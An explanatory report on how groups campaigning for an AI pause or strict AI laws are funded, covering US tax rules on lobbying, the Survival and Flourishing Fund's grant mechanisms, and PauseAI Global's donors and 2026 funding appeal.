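# How groups campaigning for an AI pause or strict AI laws are funded

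## What these groups ask for and how they can be funded

Since 2023 a number of small organisations have campaigned for governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, or to pass laws strong enough to keep a dangerous AI model off the market. They belong to the wider field of AI safety, which tries to prevent catastrophes from AI and spends most of its money on research. The campaigns earn almost nothing, so they rely on donors. The field's largest grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funded few of them. Who funds a campaign depends partly on what it asks for and partly on tax law.

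### A pause and a strict law

These groups use "pause" to mean a halt to training more capable general-purpose AI, usually under an international treaty that lasts until developers can show that their systems are safe. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands, has published one of the most concrete proposals. PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty signed by every UN member state and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The agency would approve large training runs and, later, the release of finished models. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee of its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its abilities were likely to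 exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, were exempt. PauseAI accepted that safety might never be guaranteed, in which case the halt would be permanent. A few months later, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general systems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older American organisation, has drafted its own agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start with a coalition led by the United States and China instead of all UN members. It would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of AI research, and would leave today's safe applications in use.

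Strict frontier-model legislation binds the developers of the most capable models through licences, compulsory audits, liability for harm or a power to block release. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group, drafted a model bill of this kind for Congress. It combined licensing with evaluations by independent auditors, and added hardware security, liability reform and emergency powers.

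The demands for a pause and for a licensing law overlap, since PauseAI's proposed agency would also issue permits. But a pause would stop everyone, in every country, from training a stronger system until someone has shown that it is safe, while a licensing law would let companies in one country keep training as long as they meet its conditions. A licence with conditions that no developer could meet would amount to a national pause. Where a group seeks rules also affects how it can be funded, because a bill in Congress needs people to lobby for it, and American tax law treats lobbying differently from other kinds of campaigning.

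### Organising and lobbying

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide written for the US Congress, divides lobbying into direct lobbying, which is contact with officials about legislation, and grassroots lobbying, which is an appeal to the public to press legislators about it. Grassroots organising is much broader. It includes recruiting volunteers, setting up local groups, holding protests and explaining the risks of AI to the public, and only the part that aims at legislation counts as lobbying.

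The boundary between lobbying and other advocacy is not sharp. As Chung notes, an article that urges readers to react to a general policy position can count as lobbying even if it mentions no bill. Nonpartisan research and discussion of broad social issues usually do not count. Under these definitions, protesting outside an AI company's office to ask the company to stop is probably not lobbying, but a telephone campaign for a bill certainly is. PauseAI has mostly done organising, while CAIP mostly lobbied by meeting with congressional staff.

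In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American advocacy group and grantmaker, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site. The group held its first protest in Brussels the same month and became a Dutch legal entity in February 2024. CAIP closed for lack of money in 2025, after about two years. In November 2025 MIRI published its draft agreement and Open Philanthropy changed its name.

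The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants paid mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $34 million in 2025 and $63 million in its main round of 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's grantmakers. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 round.

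### The legal forms

American non-profits get their tax status from section 501(c) of the tax code, which gives a campaign two realistic choices. One is to be a 501(c)(3), or charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of its activities.

Nobody has defined "substantial" precisely, so the law offers charities a numerical test instead. According to *Measuring lobbying activity*, a page from the IRS, the US tax authority, a charity that opts in may spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $1 million a year can therefore spend $175,000 of it on lobbying. Up to a quarter of that limit, $43,750, can go to grassroots lobbying. A charity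 that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that overspends heavily over four years can lose its status. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this test, according to a 2012 count that Chung cites. The limits are a mild nuisance for a group that relies on protests and public meetings, but they rule out most of the work of a group that exists to lobby.

Such a group can become a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without limit and may also work in elections so long as that is not its main activity. But gifts to it are generally not tax-deductible, as the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* explains. CAIP took this form. MIRI and PauseAI US, the American branch of the movement, are 501(c)(3) charities. Organisations with enough money and staff often run one of each and lobby through the 501(c)(4).

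Whichever form a group takes, the public generally cannot see the names of its large donors. Outsiders have to trace its funding through funders' grant lists, public fundraising pages and whatever the group chooses to disclose.

PauseAI's international body is a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, with the Dutch charity status called ANBI. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates both the foundation and its status to 13 February 2024. An ANBI must serve the public interest, make no profit and publish information about its plans and finances. In return, it receives gifts tax-free and donors can deduct them under Dutch tax law, though that alone does not help donors who pay tax in the United States. PauseAI's summary of the conditions includes no limit on lobbying like the American one. PauseAI also undertakes to hold no more capital than it reasonably needs for its planned work, and pays its board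 members only expenses.

### Donors who cannot pay for lobbying

The lost deduction is only part of what a 501(c)(4) gives up. Several kinds of donor can hardly give to it at all.

Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face the most detailed rules. They may pay for a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work but not its lobbying, according to Alliance for Justice's *Can a Private Foundation Make a Grant to a Non-Public Charity?* (2024). A foundation could have paid CAIP to write a report on AI accidents, but not to take that report to a senator's office and ask for a vote. When a foundation makes a grant to a 501(c)(4), it must also exercise what the tax code calls expenditure responsibility. Under the rules described in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, it must look into the recipient's history, obtain a signed commitment not to use the money to influence legislation,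 collect reports on the spending and pass the details to the IRS. Foundations have more freedom when they fund charities. They may give general support to a 501(c)(3) that does a little lobbying, as long as they don't earmark the grant for lobbying, according to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which organisations should receive grants. The sponsor sets the rules, and Fidelity Charitable's *What is a donor-advised fund (DAF)?* says account holders can generally support only 501(c)(3)s. Many employers' matching schemes, which add company money to a worker's gift, also exclude 501(c)(4)s. If a charity makes a grant to an organisation that lobbies, the grant can count as lobbying by the charity itself.

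Tristan Williams, who worked at CAIP, estimates in a footnote to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that this shuts out about 38% of American giving. Foundations supply 19% of all giving. Donor-advised funds account for about another 18%, since they took 27% of individual giving in 2022 and individuals supplied 66% of the total in 2024. Employer matching adds roughly half a percentage point ($2.86 billion out of $592 billion).

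Williams called this estimate very rough and had not confirmed that all three routes are closed. Someone familiar with the funding had said only that giving through them was at least more complicated. The claim about foundations is certainly overstated, since foundations can pay for some of a 501(c)(4)'s work. A larger problem is that the 38% covers all American giving, most of which goes to causes far from AI. A handful of very rich donors supply most of the money for AI safety, and the share of their money that tax law keeps from lobbyists could be much higher or lower than 38%.

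Legal form may matter less than the figure implies. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that individuals should fund 501(c)(4)s because institutions cannot. One reader replied that advocacy charities, including PauseAI US, were short of money too, although foundations and donor-advised funds were free to support them. The essay also records a $3 million grant from Open Philanthropy to a 501(c)(4), Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024. The largest funder was therefore able to pay a lobbying organisation, and concern for its reputation may have held it back more than the tax code did. The rules do narrow the field of donors for a group like CAIP, but the reader's objection seems right to me because they cannot explain why PauseAI US struggled.

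Individuals can give to a charity or a 501(c)(4), and the lack of a deduction for gifts to a 501(c)(4) matters mainly when the gift is large. By the same essay's calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) only about two-thirds as much. But since 2026, gifts worth up to 0.5% of a donor's income have earned no deduction, so an engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 saves no tax either way.

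### The funders and two measures of risk

Coefficient Giving advises donors and makes grants across many causes. The grants are funded mostly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* (2026) that the organization expected to put around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants in 2026. That is about 54% of the expected 2026 giving that Manifund lists for the field's main funders, down from about 72% in 2025, though the lists count some money twice.

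A smaller funder here is any grantmaker that gives less to AI safety than Coefficient Giving, even if it is large by ordinary standards. Examples are SFF, which uses panels of part-time recommenders, and FLI, whose listed 2025 grants total about $7 million. FLI's money comes largely from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A small donor is an individual who gives up to about $10,000 in a year, and a larger amount from an individual is a major gift.

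Very little AI safety funding reaches lobbyists. Williams found that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, but the public lists leave out private gifts. Someone who knew the funders gave Williams a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million a year. Williams's own estimate ranged from 1% to 15%.

A group's total income can hide how close it is to closing. Runway is the number of months for which an organisation can pay its costs from the money it already holds. For an invented group:

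- Money in the bank: $300,000
- Costs per month: $50,000
- Runway: $300,000 ÷ $50,000 = 6 months

Donor concentration is the share of an organisation's income that comes from its largest source. For the same group:

- Income in the year: $600,000
- Largest single grant: $420,000
- Donor concentration: $420,000 ÷ $600,000 = 70%

This group's income exactly covers its costs, so it looks healthy. If the funder behind the large grant leaves, the group will still spend $50,000 a month but receive only $15,000 from its other donors, and its bank balance will run out in less than nine months. Replacing the grant would take 420 people giving $1,000 each. CAIP had far less time when its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public in 2025, saying it would have to shut down within 30 days without new money.

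## How the smaller funders choose and pay

A campaign with a month of money left needs a funder that likes its work and can decide quickly. SFF, the largest of the smaller funders, has published its procedure in unusual detail.

### How SFF turns opinions into grants

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, created SFF largely to avoid choosing the recipients himself, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). If others chose them, people he met would have less reason to use a conversation to seek money. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, has evaluated grants for SFF three times.

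The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the method worked that year. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, stated how much each further dollar would be worth to each applicant. These values form a curve that normally falls, because the first $50,000 may keep a group running while the tenth $50,000 may only add to its savings. The recommenders discussed their disagreements and revised their curves. Tallinn entered curves for how much he valued giving each recommender more money to direct. A program combined all the curves into a list of grants, and Tallinn could change the amounts before finalizing them.

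In SFF's 2021 rounds, the program cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the group that recommender valued most at that moment, until the money ran out.

Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, each have $40,000 to give in steps of $10,000. A protest group and a lobbying group have applied. Ann likes both, but Ben sees no value in protests. The table shows how much each of them values a further dollar to each group, depending on how much the group already has.

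| | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: protest group | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann: lobbying group | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben: protest group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: lobbying group | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Ann goes first and gives $10,000 to the protest group, because she values a dollar for that group at 10 and a dollar for the lobbying group at 7. Ben gives $10,000 to the lobbying group. Both do the same again, so each group has $20,000. Ann now values another dollar for the protest group at only 4 and one for the lobbying group at 5, so she gives her next $10,000 to the lobbying group. Ben's next $10,000 brings the lobbying group to $40,000. Ann then values another dollar for the lobbying group at only 3, so she goes back to the protest group. Ben gives his last $10,000 to the lobbying group, which ends up with $50,000, while the protest group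 has $30,000.

The protest group gets money even though half the panel would have given it nothing. But if Tallinn had let Ben direct the whole $80,000, the group would have got nothing. SFF intends the system to favour groups that at least one recommender is excited about over groups that everyone finds acceptable.

This helped MIRI in 2025, when SFF recommended $1,607,000 for it, the third-largest of 88 grants. The median grant was about $240,000. Almost all of MIRI's money, $1,561,000, came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, a panel that looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power. The six recommenders on the Main Track contributed $46,000. Two of those six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work at MIRI, and SFF's rules in 2021 barred recommenders from funding groups where they had a conflict of interest. Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI laws, also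 got most of its money from the Freedom Track, $504,000 of $516,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also ran a simulated recommender that used the average of all the recommenders' curves. It allocated nothing to MIRI or Encode once the enthusiastic recommenders' money had reached them. Both groups' grants therefore depended on very few people, and SFF changes its recommenders from round to round.

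### Speculation grants

A full round takes six to eight months. In 2026, applications closed on 22 April, and SFF expected to announce the main results in September and pay by the end of the year. A group with enough money for six months in April would have run out in October, possibly before the grant arrived.

Speculation grants are meant to fill this gap. In February 2025 about 40 people, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls speculators, could each approve grants alone from a budget of typically $400,000. The fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* puts their combined budget at about $20 million, all from Tallinn. A speculator can approve a request within a week, though SFF sets no deadline. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Among the groups that won recommendations in 2025, these advances ranged from $10,000 to $520,000.

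SFF treats the grant as an advance on the main round. If a group has already received $50,000 and the recommenders settle on $200,000, it receives another $150,000. If they settle on $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and receives nothing more. The Secure AI Project, which advocates safety rules for AI developers, kept its $520,000 advance and received nothing more when the recommenders later settled on $383,000.

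Speculators also act as gatekeepers, because an applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure that the main panel will consider its application. A recommender can add other applications by hand but rarely does, and more than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated already had a speculation grant. A new campaign therefore usually has to persuade one of about 40 speculators before any of the twelve recommenders will consider it. The speculators include Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, so a group that wants a halt to AI development would find some sympathy among them.

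The speculators do have a reason to anticipate what the panel will like, because after each round SFF refills their budgets according to how highly the recommenders rated their grants. In SFF's own example, a speculator with $200,000 gives away $50,000. The recommenders judge the grant to be worth as much as $33,000 of the round's most valuable spending, and Tallinn chooses to refill budgets at three times that value. The speculator therefore gets back $99,000 and has $249,000. A speculator who keeps backing campaigns the panel dislikes will see their budget shrink.

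### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only if a group raises money elsewhere. One aim was to make groups less dependent on SFF. Mowshowitz found more good applications that year than in 2024, many from groups that were outgrowing what SFF could give.

Applicants choose whether to ask for a pledge, and at what rate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* allows anything from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. A gift of $10,000 therefore releases:

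- $2,500 at the lowest rate
- $10,000 at a rate of one to one
- $40,000 at the highest rate

SFF pays nothing for a quarter in which the match is less than $10,000. At the lowest matching rate, a group that receives a $10,000 gift gets no match unless it raises another $30,000 in the same quarter.

Groups accept these conditions because a pledge improves their chances of funding. The program multiplies the values that recommenders assign to a group by a factor that reflects how much outside money the pledge should attract. A lower rate increases this factor but makes the pledge harder to claim in full. Pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 round.

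MIRI took most of its grant as a one-to-one matching pledge. It had already received $215,000 as a speculation grant, and to collect all of the remaining $1,392,000 it had to raise the same amount from other people by 31 December 2025. Encode took no pledge. An established organisation can use a pledge to bring back past donors, but a volunteer group with no donor list could win one and collect very little.

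### What SFF has paid, and to whom

The totals below for 2019 to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. They cover its grant rounds but leave out the grants that a separate committee began making on its own initiative in 2024.

| Year | Total ($ million) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | One round |
| 2020 | 5.4 | |
| 2021 | 19.4 | |
| 2022 | 18.1 | |
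| 2023 | 42.3 | Includes 9.6 from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | 24.0 | Includes 4.1 for safety hardware |
| 2025 | 34.9 | |
| 2026 | 63 | Main round only |

The 2026 figure comes from Manifund's funder bulletin. SFF had expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million that year across all its rounds, including separate ones for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It has often given more than it forecast, which helps the groups it funds but makes it hard for them to plan. Excluding the 2024 hardware round, which no campaign could have used, the total fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024, though SFF had forecast an even larger fall.

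*SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that about $29 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended that year was for AI. Only a small part of that went to groups campaigning for a pause or strict laws. MIRI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group that received $772,000, together account for $2.9 million, or 8% of the round. A looser definition could add the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Institute, which runs opinion polls and lobbies and received $1,635,000, bringing the share to 14%. Even the 8% overstates the campaigns' share, because MIRI's grant was for general support and MIRI still does research.

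The 2025 list contains no grants to PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI or Stop AI. The grants on it add up to the round's full total, so none are missing. But the list leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so these groups may have applied and been turned down.

A bigger budget would not have changed the pattern much. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund worked out how its recommenders would have allocated another $15 million. MIRI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have shared $1.17 million of it, again about 8%, and the four missing groups would have received nothing.

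### SFF and 501(c)(4) organisations

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so SFF was still willing to support such groups in 2025, but Mowshowitz described SFF's grants that year as going mainly to 501(c)(3)s. SFF was looking for American donors to join its rounds with at least $250,000 each and help fill funding gaps for 501(c)(4)s and other political organisations. Mowshowitz does not explain why the donors should be American. Tallinn is Estonian, and paying for American political work with foreign money may have been part of the difficulty.

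Under the 2026 rules, a non-profit applicant must have charity status or be hosted by a charity. Read literally, this stops a 501(c)(4) from applying by itself. Hosting is common. The AI Policy Institute, for example, received its 2025 grant through a charity called the Hack Foundation. But hosting works poorly for a group that mainly lobbies, because the charity's own lobbying limit still applies.

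Dustin Moskovitz, the kind of American partner SFF had been seeking, joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 main round. The charity requirement still applied to that round, so although money for SFF's rounds has grown quickly, a lobbying group organised like CAIP has access to only part of it.

### Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and FLI

Lightspeed Grants was a 2023 programme run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs the web forum LessWrong. It took applications until 6 July from projects that might substantially change humanity's future. Applicants who could not wait for the normal decision could ask for a faster "venture grant". According to the launch post, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, SFF's speculators funded these from their existing budgets.

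Manifund gives chosen people, called regrantors, a budget to grant as they see fit. They don't need a panel's approval, so they can make small grants that would not be worth a large funder's time. The money for each grant comes from whoever funded the regrantor's budget. Mowshowitz is a regrantor and invites donors to entrust money to him through the platform. Manifund has also tried crowdfunding.

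As an SFF recommender, however, Mowshowitz refused to fund any regranting organisation because he thought he could send the money straight to good groups. Manifund received nothing in SFF's 2025 round, although the recommenders would have given its parent charity $580,000 if they had had $5 million more to distribute. Mowshowitz still thinks regranting suits people who give small sums and have little time for research.

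FLI is unusual because it campaigns as well as making grants. It can judge an advocacy group from experience, but it also has its own campaigns to pay for. Its listed grants for 2025 came to about a fifth of SFF's total. Both funders have supported Encode, and a comment on another Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors*, described FLI's grant as fairly large and SFF's as smaller.

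In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million on paper. Most of it was Shiba Inu, a token whose creators had sent him a huge quantity unasked. Few advocacy organisations have received so much at once, and it freed FLI from regular fundraising. But the gift was a one-off, so FLI's later grants depend on how much of it remains.

### One donor behind several funds

If a group had grants from both SFF and Lightspeed in 2023, Tallinn probably funded both, though the group could reasonably have told its supporters that it had two funders. SFF's total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in Lightspeed grants, because Tallinn asked SFF to count them in his round. Lightspeed's faster grants came from speculators' budgets, which Tallinn also funded.

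The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that some of the money Lightspeed recommended had already gone out as speculation grants. In those cases there was only one payment, so adding Lightspeed's recommendations to the speculation grants would count the same dollars twice.

This matters for donor concentration. Take an invented group with an income of $250,000, including separate grants of $100,000 from SFF and Lightspeed:

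- Concentration by fund: $100,000 ÷ $250,000 = 40%
- Concentration by donor: $200,000 ÷ $250,000 = 80%

The higher figure is the better guide to what would happen if Tallinn stopped giving. Likewise, under SFF's matching rules, a gift from Tallinn or from a body he funds does not count as outside money. Having two funds to apply to did give the group a second chance at the same donor's money, because different people might read its application and one might approve what the other had turned down.

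The funders also share some decision-makers. In 2025 Mowshowitz was an SFF recommender, an SFF speculator and a Manifund regrantor. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, is a speculator and helped design the speculation grants. A group that fails to convince a few well-connected people can be turned down by several funders at once, even where the donors are different.

FLI and SFF are more clearly separate. Tallinn was one of FLI's founders, but the money FLI gives away comes largely from Buterin, so a group with grants from both, like Encode, has two sources of funding. These sources also carry different risks, since Tallinn decides each year how much to give and could stop, while Buterin's gift is already in FLI's hands but will eventually run out.

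Moskovitz's money funds both Coefficient Giving and SFF's 2026 round, so a group that Coefficient Giving has never funded may now receive some of his money through SFF. A group with grants from both funders may have less diversified funding than it appears to.

Tallinn also has money in the industry these groups want to restrain. He led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and had earlier invested in DeepMind. Some critics argue that such holdings bias what funders support. Part of Tallinn's wealth also depends on the value of an AI company, which a pause would probably reduce.

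## PauseAI Global: three years of donations and one large grant

PauseAI's international body, usually called PauseAI Global, got very little money from SFF. Its main supporter was FLI, which gave it more in 2025 than all its other donors combined had given since 2023. PauseAI Global used the money to hire staff, and less than a year later it was asking the public to help it stay open.

### From a Discord server to a payroll

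Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in May 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, where the first members held weekly calls. Groups in other countries often began with one volunteer who handed out flyers or wrote to politicians, and most of these volunteers had never organised anything before. A group could collapse when one or two people got busy or moved away, which is why Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes call the growth of those years "a bit of a random walk" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026).

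The foundation that PauseAI set up in February 2024 had no full-time staff. At the start of 2025, PauseAI still said on its donation page that it could not afford any. It then found enough money for two contractors, who helped run PauseCon, a training weekend in London that more than 50 people attended that year.

Before PauseAI hired an organising director, it had about €90,000 in the bank and almost everyone worked for free, according to an old roadmap on its website. With no new money, it planned to hire the director and spend the rest on volunteers' projects. Another €200,000 would have paid for a social media director, a video maker and a web designer, and €600,000 would have added directors for campaigns, press and policy. With €1.2 million or more, PauseAI would also have funded national chapters and hired a public relations agency. Google gave it advertising credit worth $10,000 a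 month.

In September 2025 PauseAI announced the FLI grant and advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager and the heads of the British and French chapters. It also planned more conferences, advertising and targeted campaigns. At the time it had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* introduced the group's first professional chief executive around December. Fournes had spent about ten years in deep learning and then two years as a full-time volunteer for PauseAI, mostly building the French chapter. Until then, about twenty people had steered the organisation, and a different mix of them attended each meeting. A small paid team took over, reporting to a board that Meindertsma chairs. The team recruited several country organisers who had built movements before.

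PauseAI seems to have had no policy director for much of this time. Its staff list from early 2026 does not include one, and by the middle of that year the post was again among the hires the group needed money to make.

### Who gave the €715,000

PauseAI's funding page lists its donors by name and the amounts they gave. On 2 December 2025, as the new team was taking over, the page listed a total of €715,000 received since PauseAI began. The last row of the table is that total minus the named gifts.

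| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | €422,961 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants, through Colbourn | €27,528 | 4% |
| Lightspeed Grants, directly | €18,410 | 3% |
| SFF | €9,463 | 1% |
| Everyone else | €58,638 | 8% |

FLI's 59% share of donations covers two and a half years. Its share for 2025 alone must have been higher, because all of its money came that year, while some of the other gifts arrived earlier. The grant was worth close to $500,000 at the September 2025 exchange rate.

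Excluding FLI's grant, PauseAI received €292,039. About a third of that came from Colbourn, an individual donor, and more than a quarter from Conjointly, a company that sells tools for survey research. So PauseAI depended heavily on a few donors even before the large grant. If either of these two had stopped giving in 2024, the group would have had much less to spend, though it could have carried on because it had almost no paid staff.

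Part of Lightspeed's money reached PauseAI through Colbourn, probably because Lightspeed took applications in the summer of 2023, when PauseAI had no legal entity that could receive the money. Lightspeed and SFF together gave €55,401, just under 8% of the total, and both were probably passing on Jaan Tallinn's money. SFF's share, €9,463, did not come from its main 2025 round.

The named gifts come to €656,362, or 92% of the total, so small donors gave at most €58,638. They gave less if that remainder includes any gifts of more than about $10,000. The maximum rises to €86,166, or 12% of the total, if the €95,000 credited to Colbourn already includes the Lightspeed money that passed through him.

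The €58,638 averages about €1,900 a month over the 31 months from May 2023, and less than €100 for each of the 600 members PauseAI had in September 2025. The network could run on so little because its members mostly gave their time. Once it had staff, it needed money to pay them, and its members had never given much money.

### Stipends and microgrants

PauseAI did ask the public for small gifts. In December 2025 PauseAI ran an appeal called Little Helpers, with a daily video about one of its volunteers. It wanted €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers a stipend throughout 2026:

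- One stipend: €175 a month × 12 = €2,100
- Ten stipends: €21,000

A stipend of €175 a month is far below a wage, but PauseAI argued that it lets someone with a few spare hours at weekends give enough time to lead a chapter or stay in touch with politicians. Unnamed donors promised to match contributions until Christmas, so small donors may have needed to give only about half of the target. PauseAI planned to spend anything above €21,000 on volunteers' projects.

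The appeal, if it fully succeeded, would have raised about 5% of what FLI had given. That was still a lot for PauseAI's small donors, who by the calculation above had been giving no more than about €23,000 in a full year. But the money was for new stipends, not the central team's salaries, which were the larger cost.

Small gifts lose a larger share to fees. PauseAI accepts bank transfers, PayPal and payments through its online shop. The shop's fee for cards issued outside the United States is 3.9% plus $0.30, which takes $0.69, or about 7%, from a $10 payment. PauseAI asks donors giving €1,000 or more to get in touch and arrange a bank transfer.

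PauseAI has also given out grants since its early days. Under its published rules, volunteers can apply for a "microgrant", typically less than €2,000, for a project with a clear end, such as renting a hall, making a video, running a survey or helping to start a new organisation. Unlike stipends, microgrants do not cover continuing work. The organising director and the chief executive decide within a month, much faster than an SFF round. The volunteer signs a letter setting out what the money is for, usually receives it in advance, and reports back within a month of finishing. Volunteers who do not deliver cannot receive a second grant.

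By the time of the old roadmap, PauseAI had paid out more than €40,000 in microgrants. That is about 14% of what it had received from donors other than FLI by December 2025, a high share for an organisation that could not yet afford full-time staff. Small grants suit a network whose volunteers mostly need a few hundred euros for a venue. But the microgrants depend on the money available in PauseAI Global's budget, so a shortfall there would also affect volunteers who had no part in the fundraising.

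### The appeal of 2026

Da Rui and Fournes published their long appeal around June 2026, when PauseAI Global had enough money to last until October. They posted it on a forum whose readers include many people who work in AI safety or donate to it.

At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, told Da Rui and Fournes that she agreed with their position but needed more public support. They start their case for a movement from this conversation, arguing that many politicians are in the same situation. Experts can persuade these politicians that advanced AI is dangerous, but they don't act because they face pressure from the industry and none from voters. Da Rui and Fournes think more money for expert briefings won't fix this, so some funding should go to organising voters. They also argue that a group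 has to exist before a crisis, because building one afterwards takes too long.

They set out three annual budgets:

- **$300,000** would keep the executive team and pay for two PauseCons a year.
- **About $1 million** would add an operations director, a policy director, a fundraising director and two regional organisers. It would also provide seed money for new chapters, with a focus on Asia, where PauseAI had no organised presence.
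- **About $3.5 million** would pay for five regional organisers instead of two, public affairs staff in places such as Britain and the EU, a content team and the first paid campaigns. Support for chapters would grow roughly tenfold.

Under the old roadmap, PauseAI could survive on no new money. Now even its smallest budget required $25,000 a month, just to keep its executive team. Before the FLI grant, its other donors had given an average of about €9,400 (roughly $11,000) a month, less than half of that. A year of small donations would have covered about one month of this budget. PauseAI had used a single grant to take on permanent costs, and it needed either another institutional funder or several more donors like Colbourn before the grant ran out.

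This was not obviously a mistake. A volunteer network with €90,000 in the bank is safe, but it may be too small to matter, and FLI presumably gave the money so that PauseAI would grow. The weakness was in fundraising. According to the appeal, the $1 million budget would pay for a fundraising director so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". The group would therefore have to raise more than three times its survival budget before it could hire the person meant to make it less fragile. It might have been better to hire that person first, using the FLI grant.

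Da Rui and Fournes also list "diverse funding sources" among the ways PauseAI avoids diverting money from better uses. Diverse funding was only an aim, however, because one grantmaker provided 59% of PauseAI's income.

By then, the results PauseAI could show for the money included a march in London in February 2026 with about 300 participants, which it calls the largest AI safety protest so far, and the Brussels conference, which eight members of the parliament attended. Twelve chapters had taken part in a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters had sent thousands of emails to their representatives. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the international team could take in.

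These results reflect the volunteers' work more than the new staff's. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that most of the visible work of early 2026 was planned before the new team arrived and carried out by chapters, with the central organisation providing staff, money and connections. A donor deciding whether to fund the central organisation therefore had only about six months of mostly internal work to judge, such as a new charter for the chapters, a system for recording contacts and a tool for emailing politicians.

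According to the appeal, people who had come to the London march because of present-day harms from AI came round to the idea of a pause "of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. A reader who had been there disputed this, saying that nobody seemed to change their mind and that the groups behind the march had agreed beforehand to demand a pause.

Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Ten times PauseAI's budget until then would be about $2 million a year, which is between the two larger budgets. This prediction assumes that new organisers and chapters would achieve as much per dollar as the first ones, many of whom were unpaid.

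### Less than $600,000, or €715,000?

The appeal repeatedly stresses how little money PauseAI has had, less than $600,000 in total since 2023. That does not match the €715,000 on the funding page, which is roughly $830,000 at the December 2025 rate of about $1.16 to the euro and leaves out anything PauseAI received in the following six months.

The simplest explanation is that PauseAI had received €715,000 and spent $600,000. This fits Fournes's statement that PauseAI carried out everything in the post "on that budget". PauseAI would then have had at least $230,000 left in the middle of 2026. To run out by October, it would have had to spend more than $57,000 a month, over twice its survival budget of $25,000 a month. That is possible, since it was employing country organisers as well as its executive team, but surviving on $300,000 a year would then require severe cuts.

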